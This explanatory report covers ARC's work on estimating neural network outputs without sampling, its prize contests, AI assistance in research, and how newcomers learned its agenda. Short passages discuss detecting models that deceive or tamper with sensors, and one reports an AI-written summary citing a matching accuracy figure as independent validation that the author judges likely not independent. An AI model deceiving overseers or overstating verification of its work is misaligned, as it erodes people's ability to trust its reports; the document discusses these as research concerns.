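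- Winer wrote up an approach based on the Fourier coefficients of Boolean functions, a standard tool of theoretical computer science. It gives a second algorithm for the logical formulas.

ARC says these methods roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors, in every case except the permanent. As in the earlier papers, the authors wrote about subjects outside the fields of their degrees. A set theorist wrote about high-dimensional geometry, and a physicist about Boolean functions.

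### Trained networks

All of these results concern random objects. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training proceeds, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but cumulant propagation drops most high-order cumulants. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was studying a network with one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights trained. It planned to record the network's Hermite coefficients during training and give them to the estimator as advice. The cumulants are then an infinite sum over tensor networks, which are diagrams in which each node is a table of numbers. ARC had made progress on approximating this sum but had not solved the problem.

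Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. They take this idea from Terence Tao's 2007 paper on the dichotomy between structure and randomness, which discusses arithmetic progressions and the primes. ARC's recent work draws examples from number theory but rarely draws methods from it, as it does here. Nobody has yet turned the idea into an algorithm for trained networks.

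They used their estimates to train a very small student network, of width 8, to imitate a random teacher network of width 16 without running either network on any inputs. Ordinary training was slightly more efficient, possibly because sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps, whereas cumulant propagation can make the same error each time.

### Rare outputs

ARC most wants to beat sampling on rare events, whose probabilities depend more heavily on higher-order cumulants. A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the distribution has a third cumulant of 0.1, which makes it slightly lopsided, the first correction from the Hermite series raises this probability by about 44% but leaves the average of ReLU unchanged.

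Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU in their networks with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave cumulant propagation about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error was less than 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. It was more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, when no method did much better than guessing 0.

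One of those other methods estimated the mean and variance of the last input from samples, then assumed the input was Gaussian. It did worse because it ignored the third cumulant. A version that also estimated the third cumulant from samples did better, but still not as well as cumulant propagation.

ARC worked on rare outputs in language models before it turned to random networks. Gabriel Wu (not the Wilson Wu of the 2026 paper) and Hilton published *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They used small transformers with one to four layers and tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a reasonable number of samples.

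In his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling, but that importance sampling did best. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. It is still a form of sampling, so it does not meet ARC's requirement that an estimate be mechanistic.

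Unlike the later theorems, this project needed practical machine learning. Words are discrete and the weights had been trained, so the researchers could not assume Gaussian inputs or random matrices. They had to run real models, search over their inputs and measure which methods worked. Hilton had worked with language models at OpenAI. A probabilist or physicist without such experience could have contributed to the random-network paper much sooner than to this one.

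## Prize problems open to anyone

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for two matrix problems, and in 2026 it offered prizes for a contest on predicting neural networks. Anyone could enter without applying for a job, so ARC's hiring preferences had little influence on who took part. Nobody fully solved the matrix problems. In the first prize round of the 2026 contest, the best methods were mostly refinements of sampling, and AI models did much of the work. The results are therefore better evidence about which mathematics was useful than about what the entrants had studied.

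### The matrix completion problems of 2023

A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of variables is linked. An estimator may have time to calculate only some of the matrix's entries, and must then find sensible values for the rest. The choice is limited because every weighted sum of the variables must have a variance of at least 0. Mathematicians call a symmetric matrix with this property positive semidefinite, or PSD.

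In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, the group asked two questions about n-by-n matrices:

1. **Completion:** Given m entries of a matrix, including the whole diagonal, can an algorithm tell in about nm steps whether some choice of the other entries makes the matrix PSD?
2. **Approximate squaring:** Given a matrix A and a list of m positions, where m is at least of order n, can an algorithm find in about nm steps a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

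"About" allows for extra factors that grow only as powers of a logarithm. ARC also accepted a matrix as PSD if all its eigenvalues were at least −ε, for a small constant ε.

The earlier example of X, Y and Z is a small completion problem. Each variable has variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. The missing covariance of X and Z can be anything from 0.62 to 1, so a completion exists. If we add a fourth variable, W, with variance 1, covariance 0.9 with Z and covariance −0.9 with X, no completion exists, because the other three covariances force X and W to have a covariance of at least 0.216. Each of the four covariances is possible by itself, but they form a loop, and the contradiction appears only when all four are considered together. A large matrix can contain many such loops.

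The difficulty was speed. With n = 1,000 variables and m = 5,000 known entries, nm is five million, but the usual way of checking whether even a complete matrix is PSD takes on the order of n³, or a billion, steps. In the squaring problem, a valid answer always exists because AAᵀ is itself PSD, but calculating all of AAᵀ by the usual method also takes about n³ steps. Calculating one entry takes about n steps, so ARC was asking for a full matrix in roughly the time it takes to calculate the m required entries.

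ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either problem. A proof that the task was too hard would also count, if it relied on an assumption already in the literature. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. That is a much higher standard than ARC's entrance test.

### Three partial prizes

No complete solution arrived. In the Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500:

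- Elad Hazan solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a relevant paper.
- Shalev Ben-David found a reduction to computing the gamma 2 norm, a measure of a matrix's size that complexity theorists use.
- Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos explained why high precision would be hard to reach.

Bagchi and Stavrianos posted their analysis in the LessWrong discussion of *Prizes for matrix completion problems*. One natural way to complete a matrix is to put 0 in every empty place. To check whether the result is PSD, an algorithm must determine whether its smallest eigenvalue is negative. The obvious fast methods repeatedly multiply the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication is quick when most entries are 0, but the number of multiplications grows as a power of 1/ε, and ARC had allowed only powers of the logarithm of 1/ε. When ε is one in a million, even the square root of 1/ε is 1,000, while the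 natural logarithm of 1/ε is about 14. They said this argument suggested that the completion problem was hard but did not prove it. ARC later strongly suspected that the original version had no solution.

ARC did not state the winners' fields. Their contributions involved optimisation, numerical linear algebra and complexity theory. This fits the emphasis on theoretical computer science in ARC's job notices, but three small prizes are very little evidence. Stavrianos is also one of ARC's 18 known researchers and collaborators. It isn't clear whether he worked with ARC before or after winning the prize.

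The discussion also includes failed attempts. One reader claimed that the completion problem was very likely NP-hard, then withdrew the claim after rereading the proof it relied on. Another tried an idea partly to practise linear algebra and found that, in the worst case, it required inverting the whole matrix. A third asked GPT-4, which gave an incorrect solution and, when told to check it, called the problem open.

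ARC changed its research because of the contest. It had wanted an estimator whose values for the unknown covariances always formed a positive semidefinite matrix, but it now expected this to be computationally too hard. Neyman had reached a similar conclusion by proving that no fast estimator can have ARC's other desired properties and also respect every proof that a quantity is never negative, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

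ARC therefore settled for a weaker requirement. In the example with three variables, an estimator could set the missing covariance to 0, even though this gives a certain square a negative average. It would have to correct this only when someone supplied a proof that this particular average can't be negative. Complexity theory helped ARC decide which estimators to stop looking for.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

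The 2026 contest was much more practical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran it with AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets out the task, which was to write a program that takes the weights of a random multilayer perceptron with ReLU activations and estimates each neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs. This is almost the same problem as in the paper on wide random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

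A warm-up round opened on 28 May. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced the first prize round for 18 June, with networks four times deeper than in the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the networks changed again for the last round.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
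| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Arithmetic operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| First prize for score | None | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Second prize for score | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third prize for score | None | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

There were also smaller awards for helping other entrants and reporting faults. In every round, the compute budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 random inputs. The grader compared each estimate with an average over about 15,000 times as many inputs.

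AIcrowd defines the score as the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, and the lowest score wins. The share had a minimum, 10% in Phase 1, so that inaccurate programs could not win by using very little of the budget. An ordinary sampler that doubles its number of runs halves its squared error but uses twice as much of the budget, so its score stays the same. To do better, an entrant had to use less of the budget on each run, get more information from each run, or do without runs. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who entered Phase 1, plain sampling scored about 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

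### Choosing points on a sphere

One of the strongest published entries used spherical cubature, which replaces random inputs with carefully chosen points on a sphere. Its pseudonymous author, skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, describes these main steps:

1. Doubling an input to one of these networks doubles the output, so the program handles the input's length with an exact formula and has to average only over directions.
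2. In place of random directions it uses 66,048 fixed ones, which come from Kerdock codes, a topic in the theory of error-correcting codes. They form 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Averaging over them gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree 5 or less.
3. It corrects the first two layers with exact formulas for a ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs.
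4. It runs the points through the remaining layers, leaving out most neurons that almost never fire and adding an estimate of their effect.

On 100 new networks the entry scored 1.068 × 10⁻⁷, about six times better than plain sampling. The method still counts as sampling by ARC's standard, because it extrapolates from the chosen points.

The entrant measured what several of the changes were worth:

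| Change | Improvement | Knowledge involved |
|---|---|---|
| Using 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers | 2.00 times | Programming |
| Handling length exactly and pairing opposite directions | 1.45 times | Probability and geometry |
| Using Kerdock directions instead of random ones | 1.57 times | Coding theory |
| Leaving out neurons that rarely fire | 1.38 times | Experiments on the networks |

The largest gain came from one line of code. The grader supplied the weights as 64-bit numbers and counted arithmetic on them double, so converting them to lower precision halved the total. A plain sampler can make the same change, so the sixfold advantage doesn't include it. But an entrant who missed it could have chosen the points perfectly and still lost to someone with weaker mathematics.

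The title's claim that the method is provably near-optimal applies only to one measure, the sum of the sixth powers of the inner products between all pairs of points. A lower sum means better coverage of the sphere. Each point adds at least 2 to the sum, 1 from its pairing with itself and 1 from its pairing with its opposite, so the total for 66,048 points is at least 132,096. The Kerdock points reach 132,354, which is within 0.2% of that minimum, so no other set of the same size made up of opposite pairs could do much better on this measure. The proof doesn't rule out a better algorithm, and the entrant's wider claim to have reached "the floor of its class" rests on experiments.

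There is also some evidence that the Kerdock method can be improved. It gives all 129 sets equal weight. According to jamesrahenry, two other write-ups found that the right unequal weights for each network would cut the error by a factor of five, but finding those weights required looking at the true answer. After AIcrowd cleaned up the public leaderboard, the top score was about five times better than the Kerdock points should allow with that much computation, and nobody had published the method behind it.

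### Formulas in deep networks

jamesrahenry tried to do without sampling. His program worked much like cumulant propagation, but adjusted its estimates at each layer with corrections fitted to other random networks. He finished 133rd of 311. The score that skibidi toilet lists for his published method, 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, is nearly three times worse than plain sampling. The fitted corrections also make the method less than fully mechanistic, since nobody derived them from the structure of the network in question.

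ARC's method also had trouble at this depth. When skibidi toilet ran cumulant propagation on Phase 1 networks with a maximum order of 2, it used 0.8% of the budget and had a squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, close to the roughly 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ that plain sampling would have with the same share of the budget. Order 3 needed three times the entire budget, and its error was still about 34 times that of a sampler with the same resources. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that higher orders lose their advantage as networks get deeper.

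Several entrants found it better to use the formulas to guide the sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods, describes an entry by Natasha Stewart and Yangxinyu Xie, competing as Team SOX. Their program used a quick calculation to sort the neurons into those that almost never fire, those that almost always do, and those in between. It treated the first group as 0 and the second as linear, and concentrated its sampling on the rest. It scored 1.551 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than plain sampling.

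Entrants also found that multiplying the answer from a simple version of the formulas by about 0.992 reduced its squared error by a factor of three, but nobody could explain why. Two teams arrived at almost the same number by trial and error, and neither could derive it. There should be a reason under the no-coincidence principle, and finding it would probably take the kind of mathematics ARC uses rather than more tuning.

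For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that cumulant propagation's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which fell from 1/8 to 1/64. In his own tests at width 1,024, jamesrahenry found that formulas outperformed sampling up to a depth of more than 48 layers, and Phase 2 used 16. A specialist in probability might therefore do much better in Phase 2 than in Phase 1 with the same knowledge.

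Phase 2 closed on 17 October. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when Phase 2 began, and one entrant wrote that AIcrowd would announce winners on 15 November. No final standings or list of winners had been found for either phase by early December.

### Scores without methods

Most of what the entrants knew remains private. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. Competitors hoping for a score prize had good reason to keep their methods secret. The leaderboard lists usernames but not degrees, so even a published method often can't be matched to its creator's education.

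Entrants could also score well by studying the grader. One found an operation whose computation the grader undercounted, used it to reach the top ten, then reported the fault and declared the score invalid. Others used hundreds of submissions to learn the peculiarities of the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard, which happened to be unusually easy. AIcrowd removed two entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. For Phase 2, it banned all computation outside its own counting software and cut each team's daily submissions from 50 to 10.

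The Alignment Research Center (ARC) means its prize for the best algorithmic contribution to correct for some of this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC promises to favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and carefully optimised code. The results should be better evidence of which mathematics is useful than those of the score prizes, but ARC judges the entries, so its preferences again affect who wins.

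### How much AI models did

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and wanted to learn how much they could contribute to a problem with a clear numerical target. It asked entrants for the algorithmic prize to say what the models had done and to mark any explanation they had not checked themselves.

Nearly every write-up from the last week of Phase 1 reported that AI agents had run most of the experiments under a person's direction, according to jamesrahenry, who used language models himself. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report on custom methods of fast matrix multiplication, never opened a code editor during the contest and wondered whether to call the role "orchestrator" or "curious sidekick". In the discussion under *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey produced partly by a language model, another entrant said that AI tools had done most of the work and that he could have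 contributed more if he had been able to picture what the concepts meant.

Inferring entrants' training from their techniques is risky. An entry that uses Kerdock codes may come from a coding theorist, or from someone whose AI model suggested them. At least four teams used the same set of directions. jamesrahenry takes such agreement as a sign that the structure is real, but teams that consult the same few models may also get the same suggestion. The file skibidi toilet submitted has "opus5" in its name, so the AI model Claude Opus 5 may have helped, but the name doesn't show how much.

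AI models have also begun to settle theoretical questions for ARC. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report several cases where this is true, including random logical formulas, and a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found both the counterexample and the disproof during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had been unable to help with the matrix problems.

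## How newcomers learned what they lacked

People who came to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from other fields usually learned its methods by working on a small problem close to their own training. They found it harder to learn why ARC wanted the problem solved, especially in 2023 and 2024, when few people besides Paul Christiano and Mark Xu could explain the whole plan.

### Two weeks in December 2025

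*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a statistical physicist's account of a visit made at Mike Winer's invitation. The two had mutual contacts and had spoken once by phone, years earlier, when the visitor was applying to doctoral programmes.

The physicist had followed AI safety until about 2022, then stopped because of doctoral work. The popular subject at the time was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break a trained network into parts that a person can understand. The physicist knew about only one part of ARC's research, the early project on eliciting latent knowledge, which sought to make a model's reports match its internal representation of the world. The project made sense as philosophy, but the physicist couldn't see what experiment to run on an actual model.

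ARC's researchers chose small problems to suit a background in statistical physics, but the physicist doesn't say which problems they were. The routine was much like that of a university computer science lab, where each researcher has a project and regular meetings deal with whatever is holding it up.

The physicist also had to learn what the problems were for, and recommends a blog post by Eric Neyman on the matching sampling principle. The physicist then explains why sampling cannot rule out very rare catastrophes and how knowing what causes them could help, comparing this to bridge building, where engineers need quantitative physical reasons to expect a bridge to withstand heat, traffic and storms.

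This is a clear outline after only two weeks, and better than Winer could give after his first visit. By December 2025 ARC had a short principle to teach and a post explaining it. But the physicist doesn't report having to answer a sceptic's follow-up questions, which is where earlier newcomers had got stuck.

Some of what newcomers learned was unrelated to ARC's projects. ARC shares an office, Constellation, with 15 to 20 other AI safety organisations, and the physicist made a point of sitting at different tables for meals.

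### Winer's move from physics

Winer's move took more than two years. In *AI Chased Me From Academia* (2026), he says that he became frightened of AI in 2023 and called a friend at ARC, who gave him a giant reading list. He worked through it and then visited ARC for a week while still a doctoral student at the University of Maryland.

His project was to approximate the permanent of a Wishart matrix, a random covariance matrix made by multiplying a matrix of Gaussian numbers by its own transpose. Random matrices are a standard tool in quantum chaos, the subject of his thesis, so the problem suited him. But he embarrassed himself when he tried to explain how it related to AI safety. Asking ARC's employees didn't help. He understood Christiano's explanations while Christiano was in the room, but became confused again afterward.

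In 2024 Winer took a physics job at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and joined in the work of Boris Hanin, a mathematician at the university there who studies machine learning with a physicist's tools. He spent more of that year on neural networks than on physics, and published *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* with Hanin in 2025. He says that Hanin's group taught him the basics of a field that matters to ARC but in which nobody there had formal training. (He presumably means the theory of neural networks, since Christiano says his own doctorate was in statistical learning theory.)

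Winer has mixed feelings about this detour. His papers from the period were not very successful in academia and, he says, are of no use for alignment. He would probably have gained different skills if he had joined ARC at the start of 2024.

He returned to ARC for a short visit in April 2025 and for ten weeks that summer. The plan still didn't make sense to him, so he wrote down every step it seemed to require. He guessed each step's chance of success given the steps before it and multiplied the guesses to get 8.5%. He asks readers not to take the figure seriously, but to produce it he had to set out the whole plan and find the parts he doubted. He also looked for counterexamples to the matching sampling principle, and Victor Lecomte refuted them one after another.

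By the end of the summer, Winer was one of several people who could explain the agenda to outsiders. His extra training may have helped, but ARC had changed too. Christiano had been hit by a car, and the others had to continue without him. Under Jacob Hilton, they wrote down the matching sampling principle, and newcomers could now often take their questions to someone other than Christiano. Neyman writes in a post for ARC that the organization made faster progress in 2025 than in any year since he first interned there in 2022.

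Winer drew on both his physics and what he had learned at Princeton for his last problem that summer. He tried to hold both jobs for a semester, but he could think only about ARC's work and decided in December to join full-time. He asked for a contract clause specifying that he was joining as a physicist.

### Internships and supervision

Neyman had less to learn because he was already a theoretical computer scientist. In *My thesis Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology explained*, he recalls taking a year away from New York during his doctorate to decide what to do afterwards. His first internship at ARC seems to have fallen in that year. He also researched one chapter of his thesis at ARC, so some of his time there counted towards his degree. A professor or someone in an ordinary job could not so easily combine time at ARC with their existing work.

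Shortly before he joined the staff, Neyman wrote that he had interned at ARC for four to five months and that its work was just about the most interesting in the world for someone with his tastes. He was less happy with his social surroundings in Berkeley, where many people belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He suspected that the community made it harder for him to have original thoughts, perhaps because so much was going on that he spent too little time alone, or because people agreed too much about which opinions were right. Winer and the visiting physicist enjoyed lunch at Constellation and learned from it, but Neyman's experience suggests that constant conversation can make it harder for researchers to find new ideas.

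Fellows in the MATS mentoring programme meet with a mentor every week. MATS also expects them to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. A fellow who knows probability but no complexity theory could learn a good deal in that time from a colleague with the opposite background.

The public profiles of Lecomte and Wilson Wu give their fields and earlier projects but don't describe what they had to learn.

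### Reading

The best-known study guide by a member of ARC is Hilton's *Deep learning curriculum for large language model alignment*, published on 13 July 2022. He wrote it for newcomers to deep learning who already know the basics, not specifically for mathematicians. It consists mainly of papers and exercises, including a section on interpretability, and he says the selection reflects his own tastes. He expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor, so he added advice on prerequisites and easier alternatives.

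A mathematician could use the curriculum to learn how language models work. That would be good preparation for a project like the one on rare outputs from language models, but less useful for cumulant propagation, which mostly requires probability. The curriculum came out before ARC's paper on the presumption of independence, so it could not have prepared anyone for that paper's arguments.

ARC's plan is harder to read about because it keeps changing. ARC recommends that people interested in the details read the first section of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, then three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher. But Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, says that the overview and the posts came out before much of what the group now considers central. Someone who relied on them in 2026 would learn the objections to an older version of the plan.

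### Working with AI models

By August 2026, ARC's researchers were using "extensive AI assistance" in their technical work, according to Christiano's *Returning to ARC*. He doesn't say which tasks they gave the models or how they checked the results. He wanted the new automation lead to make this use more systematic, which suggests each researcher had been working out their own methods.

There is a more detailed example from another group. In the summer of 2026 Mikhail Mironov, a research fellow, published a result about stopping complexity, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). He listed who had done what:

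| Task | Credited to |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Cole Wyeth |
| Proving the main theorem | GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model |
| Sketching one proof in the appendix | Cole Wyeth |
| Completing that proof and writing the others in the appendix | GPT-6 Astra, an AI model |
| Drafting the text | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both AI models |
| Editing and rewriting | Mikhail Mironov |

A person chose the question and AI models did most of the proving. If ARC's researchers work in a similar way, newcomers may not need to master a technique before using it. A physicist who needs a fact from representation theory can ask a model to find it, prove it and explain it. Weak programming skills should also matter less than they did for Matolcsi, who was very bad at coding and thought this left him few other jobs in AI safety. MATS now treats experience running small machine learning experiments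 as optional for ARC's fellows, although it doesn't say AI is the reason.

Newcomers still have to know enough to notice when an impressive result is wrong or proves less than it seems to. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. A reader who had worked on ARC's prize contest replied with a summary, written by Claude Fable, of software that supposedly explained the networks already. For a network with 432 parameters, the summary gave an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights, and exactly the same figure from sampling as evidence that the explanation was complete.

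Anyone who knows some statistics should be suspicious of this match. An estimate from a million random inputs is typically off by about 0.0002, so it is very unlikely to agree with an independent prediction to six decimal places. The two figures probably came from the same inputs, in which case the second was not an independent test of the first. The software may still be useful, but its code was private, so other readers could not check.

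Christiano expects AI models to be weaker at conceptual research than at technical work, at least for a while, and fears that their conceptual work may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. If he is right, AI will help newcomers more with unfamiliar mathematics, which they have generally managed to learn anyway, than with judging whether the research makes sense.

### Three questions Matolcsi could not answer

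Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He regarded mathematics as his main skill. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write a public explanation of ARC's plans, but he kept putting it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He published his posts only after he left.

In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he recalls what happened when he tried to explain his job to friends. Within minutes, their questions reached something he couldn't answer. He gives three examples:

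- **Rare outputs.** He would say that ARC wanted to estimate very low probabilities. His friends would ask how anyone could work out the chance that ChatGPT says a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning. He would reply that ARC wanted to do this only as well as the model itself "knows", and could not say what that meant.
- **Anomalies.** ARC hoped to notice when a model got a good result for an unusual reason, such as by tampering with a camera instead of protecting what the camera was watching. One idea was to remove some of the model's actions and see whether the picture still made sense. His friends would ask what happened if the model built a robot to do the tampering. The answer was to remove parts of the explanation instead of the actions, and again he could not say what that meant.
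- **Explanations.** ARC wanted heuristic arguments that explained everything a model did. His friends would ask what kind of object such an argument was and how anyone could tell that it had explained something.

Matolcsi spent most of his time at ARC asking Christiano and Xu versions of these questions. Their answers sounded convincing, but when he thought them through back in his room, he found that he had not understood them. He stayed partly because he feared he would find no other work in AI safety. Later he spent his afternoons reading papers and serious blog posts from other parts of the field. After a few months he understood the field much better, and he eventually took a job at the European AI Office.

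Proving a theorem would not answer any of the three questions. A mathematician who doesn't know what "explain" means can work on the permanent of a random matrix, but can't decide whether the permanent is worth working on. More courses in probability or complexity theory would not have helped Matolcsi decide, because ARC had not yet defined the terms. Turning a vague idea into a definition is also a mathematical skill, but students practice it less than solving problems somebody else has stated. Winer, who trained as a physicist, had run into the same difficulty in 2023.

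The difficulty may also have been with ARC's plan. Matolcsi says he can't tell whether he failed to understand sound arguments or cleverer people had talked themselves into bad ones. He adds that colleagues working on narrower problems could reasonably trust others about the overall plan. If he is right, mathematical training may be enough for much of ARC's work, as long as someone else can tell which problems matter.

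One colleague disputed Matolcsi's account of how basic the gap was. He might have misunderstood some finer details, the colleague thought, but not the basics, since his objections came several layers deep in the argument. Matolcsi answered that friends who knew nothing about ARC reached the same objections in a few minutes. Both could be right, since objections that are easy to think of can still need a complicated answer.

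### Replies from Xu, Hilton and Christiano

The main objection in Matolcsi's posts concerns facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an explanation of the model should treat this as given. But it would be dangerous to treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given too, since the model could be only pretending. Matolcsi did not see how an algorithm would determine which facts to treat as given and which to investigate.

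It could also investigate too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looked for the deepest explanation might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception.

Xu replied with a comparison to ordinary training. A language model's designers choose a measure of error, and training determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives from others by reducing that error. Xu hoped that a suitable measure of an explanation's quality would do the same. Deception would then require an explanation, because a deceptive model's good behaviour results from its own planning and is not a bare fact about the data. Matolcsi could see why training finds whatever makes a model perform well, but not why the search for explanations would reliably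 find deception, which may not affect performance.

Hilton thought the best reason to pursue the research was the more limited goal of developing a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He agreed that even this was "incredibly daunting and ambitious". At first he hoped to leave the problem of unexplained facts until later. After talking to others, he accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, and that ARC should do some work on it in parallel.

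Christiano replied in 2026, after his return, that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the questions than in 2025, and that these answers were bolder and easier to prove wrong. ARC had once been willing to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Now it wants to explain everything inside a fully specified computation, and it accepts unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. In the chess example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a lot of games.

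He also said that ARC no longer needed to ration attention between important and unimportant facts when explaining a network. It hopes to find one explanation, roughly as long as the network, that captures all the structure training has put into it. The estimator would handle the remaining, unstructured detail by using more computing time on each question. Christiano admitted that attention must still be rationed when deciding which facts about the outside world to learn, and that the new version makes the plan look much more ambitious.

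His reply doesn't settle all three questions that Matolcsi's friends asked. A few months before Christiano's return, Winer wrote candidly for the Alignment Research Center about what was missing.

| Question | ARC's answer in 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How well should ARC estimate a rare output's probability? | At least as well as a sampler with the same computing time | A method for large trained networks |
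| How would ARC detect a good result that came about for the wrong reason? | None that Winer could state | A precise conjecture; Winer thought that nobody at ARC could spell out how it would work |
| What is an explanation? | Advice that makes an estimator accurate | A definition of "mechanistic", and a single non-trivial example of learned structure that ARC fully understood |

A newcomer in 2026 could therefore get a definite answer to the first question and much of an answer to the third. They would do no better than Matolcsi on the second, because ARC had mostly set aside that part of the plan. With the new answers, a mathematician knows what to try to prove or refute, which is a real improvement, but the answers still don't show that ARC can succeed. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

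### People who left no account

The four people who gave the fullest accounts of learning on the job all got into ARC. Winer works there and says one purpose of his essay is to encourage applications. The visiting physicist ends by telling readers that ARC is hiring. Neyman wrote his comment shortly before starting there. Only Matolcsi regretted staying, and ARC supported him in writing his criticism.

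In its 2025 application form, ARC said it expected to invite at most about half of its visitors to stay. Many visitors must therefore have left without an offer, but none is known to have written about it, unless the physicist is one of them. In one post, ARC credits work by Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos and Jiawei Li, among others. They are not known to have written about what they had to learn either.

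People may also keep quiet about their difficulties while they are in the job. Matolcsi usually avoided explaining his research to outsiders, and two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about it. Winer described his confusion in 2023 only after he had overcome it. Confusion about ARC's plan was therefore probably more common than these few accounts suggest.

The one account by a rejected applicant is a forum post by a postdoc in integrable systems, a field that studies equations with enough structure to be solved exactly. The postdoc reports reaching the second round for ARC's group in the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post as written or assisted by a language model, so it is usable only for the author's field and result. It shows that an advanced background in mathematics was not enough for this applicant to get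 in, but it doesn't show what the postdoc lacked.
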